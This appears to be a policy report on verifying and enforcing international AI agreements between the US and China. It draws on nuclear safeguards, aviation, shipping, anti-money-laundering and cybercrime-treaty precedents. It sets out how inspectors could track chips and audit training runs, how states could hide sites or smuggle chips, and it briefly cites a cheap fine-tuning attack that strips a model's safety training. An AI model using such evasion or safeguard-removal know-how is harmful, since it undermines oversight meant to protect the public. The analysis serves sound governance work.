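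Chips are easier to count than plutonium. A plant that processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 10 kg, more than a significant quantity, through measurement error alone. Chips have serial numbers and, unlike plutonium, do not get stuck in pipes. But plutonium is dangerous in itself, whereas 10,000 chips could be training a dangerous model or running a shopping website. An inspector who has counted the chips knows where to look, but still needs a way to find out what they have been computing.

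Third, critics argue that the IAEA has failed at its own job. In 1991 the world discovered that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had been running an extensive nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had missed it because they checked only the plants Iraq had declared. West Germany, Japan and others had insisted on narrow access when the system was designed, partly because they feared industrial espionage. The IAEA responded to the discovery with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which helps inspectors look for undeclared sites.

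IAEA inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared, and the agency's Board reported it to the Security Council the next year. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A better treaty could fix the problem in Iraq, where inspectors lacked the right to look in the right places, but no inspection method can fix governments' failure to stop North Korea's programme after inspectors had raised the alarm.

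Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear technology and AI is useful even where the two differ, because finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. That is a fair defence of studying the IAEA, but it doesn't show that copying the agency would work.

### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose an inspector wants to detect any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of that speed. Each chip then performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> per day:

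10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A company can reach that total by running many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. The power use and visible signs in the table below come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, or follow from its figures.

| H100 chips | Time needed | Power | What a satellite could show |
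|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 MW | Air conditioning like a hospital's |
| 100 | 79 years | 0.1 MW | A shipping container |

Newer chips or less precise arithmetic would shorten these times. A yearly visit might suit the 10,000-chip site but could easily miss the whole run at the 100,000-chip site. Inspectors would have to visit the larger site about once a month, for the same reason that the IAEA checks plutonium more often than low-enriched uranium.

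At this threshold, satellites can find the sites that could finish a run within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. They warn that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis, and that a government trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed.

Inside a data centre, an inspector could count chips, check serial numbers and read the electricity meter. Fast cables linking thousands of chips would suggest training, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly. But the inspector could not learn from any of this how large the training run was or whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

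### What verification can do today

*Verification* means the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. For AI, these include checks on how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly, according to a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
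|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Video checks available, no global register | Misses chips that owners already hide |
| Visiting data centres | Possible now | Needs many inspectors and gives only snapshots |
| Checking what chips computed | Early tools and prototypes | A powerful state might defeat them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now | Depends on who is willing to talk |

Much of the work on tracking chips aims to enforce American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera. It also proposes asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had resold those chips could not return them. The paper suggests that such checks could later support an international agreement. China would probably see the checks as American enforcement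 tools, so an international body would have to run them and apply them to American data centres too.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as possible now and cites existing inspection regimes as precedent. The most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits, taking chips apart and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compared 24 of the nuclear agency's tools with possible AI versions. One of the most practical was a shared database of public information, such as model releases and chip shipments, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Confidential lists of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the nuclear inventories, scored low because no organisation has the power to demand them.

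Checking what chips computed is the hardest part technically. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six separate ways to catch a violation. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and spies. They found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

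One check would be a spot audit of a training run. The company would declare the run and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors would pick a short stretch, repeat it on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. They would also compare the computing in the declared run with what the site's chips could have done in that time. If 10,000 chips were busy for 290 days but the declared run accounts for only 100 of those days, the company would have to explain what the chips did for the other 190.

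*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's connection to the outside world instead. A device records *hashes*, short codes that change if the data changes, for all the traffic. If the inspector asks later, the company must show that its declared work matches the recorded codes. The inspector doesn't have to read the traffic when the device records the codes.

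Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Their effectiveness would probably also differ between countries, since an engineer in California might lose a job for talking to an international inspector, while one in Hangzhou could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets.

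Estimates of how long the rest would take are fairly short. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that minimal versions could take months and more robust ones a few years, if a national government made them a priority. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) also expects a more complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. These estimates are of what is technically possible, and the diplomacy could take much longer. The IAEA took 14 years from its founding to approve safeguards for a country's whole civilian nuclear industry, and 40 to adopt the Additional Protocol.

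### Inspecting without stealing

An AI inspector with full access to a model could copy it and take away a product that cost billions of dollars to develop, whereas a nuclear inspector can't leave a reactor with the plutonium. Governments also have reason to worry about spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government, and Chinese officials would surely remember that if a regulator sent Americans into a data centre in Guizhou.

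The inspectors would have secrets to protect too. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass.

*Confidential computing* could protect both sides. It uses hardware features to run a program on private data and reveal only the result. The inspector would learn whether a model had passed a test without seeing the model, and the developer would not see the test questions. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties checked each other's code and then ran it on data each kept private. Recent Nvidia chips support the technique.

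Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The developer's hardware would record tamper-evident codes during training. Later, the developer would bring the underlying data to the neutral site, where a program that both sides had examined would check it against the codes and the rules.

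Nobody has yet built such a centre for a treaty. The two governments would also have to agree on whose chips to use, since each would suspect the other's chips of containing back doors.

### Smuggled chips, open weights and cheaper training

Inspectors can only check the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which public sources link 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

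Some of those chips may be smuggled. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which would take a year and a half to finish a 10<sup>26</sup> run. The total smuggled matters more than any one network. If less than 5% of the smuggled computing power that Epoch AI estimates is in China were gathered in one place, it could finish the same run in about 100 days.

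Chinese companies with smuggled chips would also have good reason not to declare them. Declaring them would give the US government evidence of the crime and reveal gaps in its export controls. A treaty would probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips that owners declare at the start, though the US Congress would dislike that.

Inspectors can do little about an open-weight model once its developer has released the files. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. No data centre inspector would notice so little computing. A regulator would have to test an open-weight model before release and assume that someone will remove its safeguards afterwards.

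The whole approach gradually weakens as training needs less computing. If better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous ability to a tenth, a 290-day training run that now takes 10,000 chips would take 1,000, which could sit in a building that looks ordinary from above. The regulator could lower its threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, which would make the hidden run illegal but no easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before monitoring of known ones does.

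They also point out that inspectors who tracked every new chip from the factory would only have to search for chips already hidden when the agreement began. Governments could therefore start a chip register before settling the rules it would enforce. Each year they wait, factories add millions of chips that inspectors may later have to find.

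## What do aviation, shipping and financial-crime bodies show about enforcing common standards?

China and the United States both belong to the main standard-setting bodies for aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and for shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Both are also members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering. Unlike the IAEA, these bodies mostly check how well each government supervises its own airlines, ships or banks. Other countries can then turn away planes, ships or money from places with weak supervision.

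This kind of enforcement doesn't require members to share political values or to let foreign inspectors into most companies. But it depends on the threat of losing foreign markets, and the United States and China can each supply themselves with AI models.

### How an aviation standard becomes binding

ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member states, manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. These appear in 19 annexes to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, and in six sets of procedures. Separate annexes cover pilots' licences, the airworthiness of planes and accident investigation.

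A new aviation standard typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption. According to a chart by ICAO (2018), it needs the support of two-thirds of its governing Council. Member states then have three months to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority object. It starts to apply about eight months after the Council's vote.

A country can still depart from a standard by *filing a difference*. Article 38 of the convention requires it to tell ICAO immediately how its own rules differ, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. Governments can therefore join without accepting every rule, but other countries don't have to accept the rules they follow instead. Chinese law, for example, recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023, *International Governance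 of Civilian AI*).

An AI regulator could also let countries file differences from its standards. A difference on the format of labels for AI-generated content would cause some inconvenience. If a country filed one on testing whether models can help people make biological weapons, other members would need the right to keep that country's models out.

### Market access as punishment

ICAO audits each government's oversight of aviation and publishes the results, but it can do little to a country that fails. It calls implementing its standards a sovereign responsibility of states. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two sanctions, both tied to formal disputes. Members can suspend a country's voting rights, and they must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling.

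The stronger pressure comes from countries that airlines want to fly to. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends a team to another country's aviation authority for about a week. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight elements of oversight that the team checks, such as the training of inspectors and the power to resolve safety problems. A country that fails any of them goes into Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones.

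The FAA kept Mexico in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines could not open new American routes, while their American competitors could. China was in Category 1 in the FAA's April 2025 ratings, so its airlines already depend partly on an American judgment of a Chinese regulator.

The EU goes further and bans airlines. In June 2026 its list covered 154 airlines, 126 of them because of inadequate oversight by the 16 countries that certified them, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). The same update took all Kyrgyz airlines off the list, and the Commission credited the country with 20 years of progress in oversight. After an ICAO audit in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train its officials.

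Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better engines and navigation must explain much of the drop, but common standards helped spread them.

Audits of national regulators can still miss serious failures. The FAA had let Boeing do much of the safety checking on its own 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. A body that certified AI regulators could similarly approve a country that had good laws but left the testing to its companies. Each member would therefore need to keep the right to block a foreign model on its own judgment.

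### What aviation offers that AI does not

Governments joined ICAO because planes cannot cross borders without shared radio procedures, landing rights and recognised licences. They also joined to protect themselves from one another's mistakes, since a badly maintained foreign plane can crash in their cities. Both reasons applied to China and the United States throughout their political disputes.

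An airline needs a country's permission to land there, but governments have much less of this control over frontier AI. Anyone in Kenya can run a downloaded Chinese model without any agreement between the two governments. Countries still share the risk, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people everywhere.

Accident investigation may be the most useful part of aviation to copy. Under ICAO's rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered can take part. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists incident investigation among the strengths of the aviation and shipping systems, but warns that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

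Even this rule has failed when an accident was politically sensitive. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China with 132 people on board. American investigators took part, as the rules allow. The rules call for a final report within a year if possible, but three years later China had not published one. An AI regulator would probably have the same trouble with an incident that a government considered a threat to social stability.

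### Inspecting ships in foreign ports

The IMO, another UN agency, writes safety and pollution rules for shipping. A ship's *flag state*, the country where it is registered, must inspect it and certify that it meets the rules. Many flag states have little connection with the ships they register. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands account for more than 40% of the world's tonnage, partly because registering there is cheap and easy.

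Ports provide a second check. An inspector can board a foreign ship, look at its certificates and lifeboats, and detain it until the owner fixes any serious faults. Regional groups of ports share the results to focus inspections on ships registered in countries with bad records. China belongs to the Asia-Pacific group, and the US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

The main shipping treaties also require member countries' ports to give ships from non-member countries "no more favourable treatment" than members' ships. A government can't exempt its ships by staying out of a treaty, because those ports will hold them to the same rules.

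The IMO also audits governments, and the audits have been compulsory since 2016. It cannot punish a country that fails, but Trager and colleagues describe how other countries can, by detaining its ships or refusing them entry. Ships from countries that meet the standards may also face delays and costly inspections after visiting the failing country's ports, which gives their owners a reason to avoid those ports.

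Rival countries accepted these shipping rules because they all trade by sea and an oil spill can reach any coast. China, for example, needs foreign ports for its exports. For AI, the closest equivalent to a port is the market where a company sells its model, and the EU already applies its rules to foreign developers who sell in Europe. This works for paid services but not for model files downloaded from foreign websites.

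### Grey and black lists for money laundering

The G7 countries set up the FATF in 1989, without a treaty. It has 40 members, including China, which joined in 2007, and regional partner bodies extend its rules to more than 200 countries and territories.

In a *mutual evaluation*, experts from other countries first compare a country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations. They then visit to judge whether the laws work, against 11 outcomes such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. Trager and colleagues consider this second step a model for AI, because a country can pass a good law and never enforce it.

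The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on its *grey list*, which means they agree to a plan and it monitors their progress. The *black list* is for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran. Members must tell their banks to take extra care with blacklisted countries and can impose stronger restrictions. Two IMF economists, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing alone reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

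Pakistan spent more than four years on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from 2018, although it is one of China's closest partners. China reportedly objected at first and then gave way. Before leaving the list in 2022, Pakistan tightened its laws and imprisoned the founder of a militant group. China was willing to let a technical body put pressure on a close partner, at least over terrorist financing.

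The FATF has been much more lenient with large economies. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest rating for information about who really owns companies, a weakness that makes shell companies useful for hiding money. A 2019 evaluation also found serious gaps in China's ownership information. Neither country has ever been on the grey list.

The share of countries that comply on paper with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to figures that Trager and colleagues cite. They admit that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

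China wanted its banks to do business abroad, and most of that business runs through dollars and American banks. Frontier AI has no equivalent that every country must use. Advanced chips come closest, but the United States already withholds many of them from China, so it has fewer left to threaten to cut off.

### Trade limits in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them, unless the non-member could show that it was following the rules. Trager and colleagues suggest that American industry supported the treaty partly because it wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. China joined in 1991, after members had agreed on a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. American AI companies might also support a treaty that held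 their foreign competitors to the same rules, but for China an offer of chips would probably matter more than money.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that combines features of the aviation, shipping and financial bodies. It would certify countries' regulatory systems rather than individual companies or models, an approach called *jurisdictional certification*.

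The organisation would cover only civilian AI, leaving out systems built under direct state authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. It would first agree on minimum safety standards with national regulators and companies. Each country would then write the standards into its own law and supervise its own companies.

As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license three things:

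- **Models** trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Developers would tell the regulator about the training method, data and hardware before they started.
- **Companies** that train such models. They would have to show that they can protect the models from theft and have followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres** with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They would have to account for their chips and refuse to serve unlicensed companies or projects.

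The organisation would examine each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and grant or refuse a certificate. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to punish violations itself.

Members would enforce the system through trade. Suppose a company trains a model in Norland, which has no certificate. Members would refuse to import the model or a translation app built on it in Sudland, even if Sudland has a certificate. They could also refuse to sell chips to Norland. Trager and colleagues argue that trade law allows such limits under its exceptions for safety and national security, as long as a government doesn't use them as disguised protection for its own industry.

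In a stricter version, a country would have to put these trade limits into its own law before it could get a certificate. Each government would normally prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but here punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to change its law to avoid taking part. However, if one very large market left, others might follow and the stricter system could collapse.

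The proposal suits China and the West in some ways. Chinese and American officials would each examine their own country's laboratories, which reduces the danger of spying. Trager and colleagues accept that societies have different values and want common rules only for shared risks, starting with public safety. China could therefore keep its content rules, and the EU could keep its stricter privacy law.

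Some secrets could still leak through the standards. To choose a sensible compute threshold, for instance, the organisation would need to know how efficiently the best developers can train a model. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country could recommend a standard without explaining why it is needed, though they expect this to persuade fewer members. A Chinese delegate would have little reason to accept an American limit on training without an explanation.

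### Would it bind the United States and China?

Neither country would meet these example standards today, because neither licenses the training of models. Even the EU would fall short, because its AI Act sets a higher compute threshold and doesn't require a licence to train. The organisation would have to start with easier standards or give its founders several years to comply.

After that, the trade threat would affect countries very differently:

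| Country without a certificate | What it could lose | What it could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Small country with no large developer | Foreign chips, models and cloud services | Models it has already downloaded |
| EU member | American chips and models, and sales of its own AI products | A few European models |
| United States | Foreign customers, and possibly Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips | Its own models and most of the world's AI computing power |
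| China | Foreign customers and any advanced chips it can still buy | Its own models and less advanced chips |

Suppose a country's AI companies earn $20 billion a year from certified countries, and following the standards would cost them $5 billion. The country gains by joining, because staying out would lose it $20 billion to save $5 billion. If only $3 billion came from certified countries, it would save money by staying out.

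The United States is nearer to the first case, since its companies sell AI worldwide. But a ban would also hurt the countries imposing it. European businesses that use American models every day would have to switch to weaker European ones or, if China had a certificate, to Chinese ones. Washington would probably doubt that the EU would go through with it.

China is nearer to the second case. Many of its best models are free to download, so a ban on selling them would cost their developers little. A ban on all goods that embody uncertified AI would hurt China far more, because it could cover cars and phones as well as chatbots. It would also be very hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that global supply chains can make it almost impossible for a regulator acting alone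 to examine AI products.

Under a variant by Belfield, only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. China would have a strong reason to join if a certificate guaranteed access to them, but Trager and colleagues don't offer that guarantee. They expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. China could therefore follow every rule and still not get the chips. To guarantee access, the United States would have to promise to relax its controls for certified countries, which would conflict with its aim of staying ahead. The offer will also lose value as Chinese chips improve.

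Neither country can therefore force the other to join by closing its markets. Each would join only if it wanted the other's companies supervised and would accept the same for its own. Certification would then let them examine each other's regulators, while the threat of closed markets would mainly put pressure on other countries. Trager and colleagues note that the major powers share an interest in stopping smaller actors from threatening them, for instance with open-weight models. Smaller countries could reasonably complain that they would lose trade for failures that went unpunished in the two countries building most of the technology.

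### Taiwan's place

China opposes Taiwan's membership of UN bodies because it regards the island as part of its territory. Taiwan manages busy airspace but has no seat at ICAO. In 2013, when its government had better relations with Beijing, it attended the organisation's assembly as a guest. ICAO did not invite it to the next one, in 2016, after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. Early in 2020, as COVID-19 spread, ICAO's Twitter account blocked users who raised Taiwan's exclusion.

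Taiwan follows ICAO's standards without a vote on them, and planes still fly safely over it. Leaving Taiwan out of an AI regulator would do more damage, because TSMC's factories there make almost all advanced processors. If the regulator could not deal officially with Taiwan's government, it would have trouble registering most of the chips where they are made.

China and Taiwan both belong to the FATF's Asia-Pacific partner body, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei". An AI body that certifies "jurisdictions" could use the same name for Taiwan, and Beijing would probably accept this more easily if the body were outside the UN. Trager and colleagues leave open whether their proposed organisation should be a UN agency.

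### Slow rule-making

An ICAO-style rule on AI would take about 32 months, with two years for adoption and eight more months before it applied. Trager and colleagues reported in 2023 that model size had been doubling every ten months. At that rate, models would grow about ninefold before the rule applied.

Changing the organisation itself takes even longer. In October 2016, ICAO's members signed an amendment adding four seats to its 36-member Council. The amendment took effect in June 2026, and ICAO's *Assembly 43rd Session (Extraordinary)* (2026) puts the election for the new seats in November. The IMO's 2004 treaty to stop ships from spreading invasive species in their ballast water took 13 years to come into force.

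The FATF can move faster because national parliaments don't have to ratify its recommendations as they would a treaty. It extended them to cryptocurrency businesses in October 2018 and added detailed guidance eight months later. Trager and colleagues favour similar flexibility for AI and suggest that a private or public-private body could provide it. Such a body would find it harder to persuade governments that it had the right to set rules for them.

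### Financial rules turned against charities

In its recommendations, the FATF tells governments to stop terrorists from raising money through charities. An early version described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to such abuse, and some governments used the rules against their critics. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law, presented as a response to the FATF, that let the interior minister suspend an organisation's staff if they faced terrorism charges. Turkey has often brought such charges against journalists and human rights workers. The same year, Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the account details of dozens of organisations and journalists, many of them critical of the government.

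The FATF dropped the phrase in 2016 and revised the recommendation again in 2023, telling governments to concentrate on real risks and avoid disrupting legitimate charities. The changes came long after the first complaints, and they don't undo national laws already passed.

Governments could abuse AI rules in similar ways. A government required to control dangerous open-weight models could use that duty to prosecute an activist for running an uncensored one on a laptop. An AI regulator could discourage this by limiting the duty to large developers and data centres, and by lowering the rating of any country that applied the rules to anyone else.

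## What happened when states that disagree on free speech wrote joint rules for the internet?

Rules for the internet often touch on speech, which aviation and shipping rules seldom do. China, Russia and the Western democracies have negotiated two global treaties in this field. In 2012 they met in Dubai to revise the treaty on international telecommunications, and 55 countries refused to sign the new version. In 2024 they agreed on a UN treaty against cybercrime, which isn't yet in force. China, the EU and the United Kingdom have signed it, but the United States has not.

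The cybercrime treaty got further mainly because it leaves political speech off its list of crimes and lets a country refuse to help punish someone for their opinions. China and Russia have since asked to extend the list, and China wants it to include false information spread with AI.

### Two ideas of who should govern the internet

A 2010 Chinese government white paper declared that the internet inside China is under Chinese sovereignty. China's 2017 strategy for cooperation in cyberspace added that countries should respect one another's right to choose how they develop and regulate the internet, and should take part in governing it as equals. China's position paper at the UN in July 2026 applied the same principle to digital technology in general, calling it digital sovereignty.

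China wants other governments to leave its content rules alone, and it wants all governments to have an equal say in how the global internet works. It had a fair complaint about the second point in 2012, because ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinated the world's domain names under a contract with the US Commerce Department. The contract gave the US government a role that no other government had.

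Western governments prefer a *multi-stakeholder* model, in which companies, engineers, campaigners and governments make decisions together and no government has the final say. They also argue that human rights limit what a state may do online. In July 2012 the UN Human Rights Council, whose members included China, declared without a vote that the rights people have offline also apply online. Members could agree easily because the declaration gave nobody the power to check whether states complied.

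The word "security" causes much the same confusion here as *anquan* does for AI. Just Security explains that Russia's 2000 information security doctrine was also about controlling what citizens could see. One delegate could therefore read a clause on security as protecting cables, while another read it as blocking websites.

### Dubai, 2012

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. Its main regulations dated from 1988 and dealt largely with international telephone traffic. In December 2012, 151 member states met in Dubai to revise them, covering subjects from mobile roaming to fraud, according to Pepper and Sharp of the network equipment company Cisco.

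Russia proposed a new article on the internet. It would have given governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, and a sovereign right to regulate their "national segment". At the end of the first week, a website leaked a draft along similar lines from Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and several other Arab states. The sponsors withdrew it two days later, but milder provisions survived and still divided the conference:

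| Provision | What it did | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | Told governments to try to keep international networks secure | "Security" could be read to include content |
| Spam | Told governments to try to limit unsolicited bulk messages | Filters examine messages, and could block political ones |
| Access | Recognised member states' right of access to international services | It gave a right to governments, not people |
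| Internet resolution | Called, without binding force, for all governments to have an equal role in internet governance | It brought the internet into the ITU's remit |

The final treaty expressly excluded the content of communications, but this didn't reassure the United States. According to a VOA editorial setting out the American position, the changes could still invite governments to examine and regulate content, and vague new definitions might extend the rules to private networks.

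The conference's decision-making made the disagreements worse. Late on 12 December the chairman asked delegates to show whether they supported the internet resolution, saying he only wanted a feel for the room, and then treated the resolution as adopted. The next day, according to EDRi's *WCIT*, delegates were debating a reference to human rights in the preamble when Iran called for a vote on the access clause. Countries under American sanctions wanted this clause because they had lost access to some online services. It passed by 77 votes to 33, and the United States announced that it would not sign the treaty.

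Access Now's *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) points out that the ITU normally decides by consensus. But by February 2013, 89 countries had signed the conference's treaty and 55 had not. China, Russia and Brazil signed, while the United States, the EU's members, Japan, India and Kenya refused, so the split was not simply between rich democracies and everyone else.

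The new rules took effect in 2015 among the countries that accepted them, while the 1988 rules still governed their dealings with the rest. Two ITU expert groups later spent several years reviewing the regulations without agreeing on what to change. The same governments kept meeting at the ITU to divide up radio frequencies. They all need to agree on frequencies because a transmitter on one side of a border can interfere with a receiver on the other.

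Governments did not take control of internet names and addresses. In 2014 the United States offered to give up its oversight of ICANN, which coordinates them, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Its contract with ICANN ended in 2016. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, which became permanent in 2025, hosts discussions but has no power to make decisions.

### From a Russian draft to a cybercrime treaty

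The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 was already a treaty on cybercrime, and it had 82 parties by June 2026 (*State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026). Russia never joined, and many governments in poorer countries saw it as a European text that they had no part in writing. Lawfare describes how Russia used that resentment to win support for a UN treaty. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start work on one, with the United States and the EU's members against.

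Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* reports that Russia wanted the UN cybercrime treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got one on hacking and fraud. The treaty, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), creates eleven crimes. Most concern attacks on computers, forgery, fraud and laundering the proceeds. The other three concern sexual content or conduct: child abuse material, grooming, and sharing intimate images without consent.

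Several of these definitions could be useful for AI. Under Article 13, online deception counts as fraud only if it causes someone to lose property and the culprit acts dishonestly for gain. That would cover a scammer who clones a relative's voice, but not a rumour about an official. China and most EU members have therefore already signed a definition of online deception that leaves politics out. The article on intimate images is less useful, because it requires the image to have been private when someone recorded it, so it probably doesn't cover a nude that AI generates from an ordinary holiday photo.

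Russia and its supporters got more of what they wanted in the rules on evidence. Countries must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it does not involve a computer. Each government writes its own criminal code, so a country could bring criticism of its leaders under this rule by setting a maximum sentence of five years for it.

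### The fight over the safeguards

In January 2024 Iran argued that a crime treaty should not refer to human rights, because the UN treaty against corruption did not. Russia, China, India and others supported it, according to GI-TOC (2024), a research group on organised crime. At the last session, that August, Iran forced votes on deleting several clauses. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records the results:

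| Clause | What it does | Votes to delete, keep, abstain | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2) | Bars governments from reading the treaty as permission to suppress rights | 23, 102, 26 | Abstained | Delete |
| Article 14(3) | Lets a country cover only child abuse material that is visual or shows a real person | 51, 94, 10 | Delete | Delete |
| Article 24 | Requires proportionate police powers, subject to safeguards such as independent review | 11, 110, 30 | No vote recorded | Delete |
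| Article 40(22) | Lets a country refuse to help punish people for their political opinions, religion or ethnicity | 25, 109, 17 | Delete | Delete |

All four clauses stayed in the treaty. The committee then approved it without a vote, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. China's votes are a warning for AI negotiators because it opposed the clause that most directly protects dissidents abroad. India, a democracy, also voted to delete that clause and Article 6(2).

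Article 14(3) shows how a treaty can accommodate different national laws. Some countries ban drawings and written stories that sexualise children, while US law protects some of that material. The clause lets each country decide whether to ban such material, but all must criminalise images of the abuse of real children.

### How the safeguards work in practice

The main safeguard, Article 6(2), begins with the words "Nothing in this Convention shall be interpreted as permitting suppression of human rights". This rule of interpretation prevents a government from claiming that the treaty authorises or requires censorship, but it doesn't repeal the government's own censorship laws or create a court where a victim could complain.

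The clauses on refusing help have more effect. Suppose Norland, the hypothetical country that forbids mocking its president, punishes the offence with up to five years in prison. A Norland citizen in exile mocks the president using an email account with a company in Sudland, and Norland asks Sudland for the account data. The treaty covers the request because the maximum sentence is longer than four years.

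If the two countries have no older treaty on legal assistance, Sudland can refuse because mocking the president is not a crime there. It can also refuse if it has substantial grounds for believing that Norland wants to punish a political opinion, or if helping would harm its own essential interests. It has to give reasons for any refusal.

Now suppose the email company is in Eastland, which also jails people for mocking leaders. Eastland can't argue that the conduct is legal at home. It could still refuse because Norland wants to punish a political opinion, but it probably wouldn't want to. If it hands over the data, other members may complain that it broke Article 6(2), but they might have no court to take it to, because the treaty lets countries opt out of having the International Court of Justice settle disputes. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*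 shows that Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, the first three countries to ratify, all opted out.

Qatar, one of the first three countries to ratify, also rejected all three articles on sexual offences, saying that they contradict Islamic law and the country's social values. So it opted out even of the rule against child abuse material, which would be the easiest content rule for China and the West to share.

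### Who has signed, and why rights groups objected

In October 2025, 72 parties signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi, including China, Russia, the EU and the UK. Germany, Canada, India, Norway and the Netherlands followed in 2026. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports 96 signatories by early December, including about two-thirds of EU countries. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three. China, Russia, the EU and the UK have not yet ratified it.

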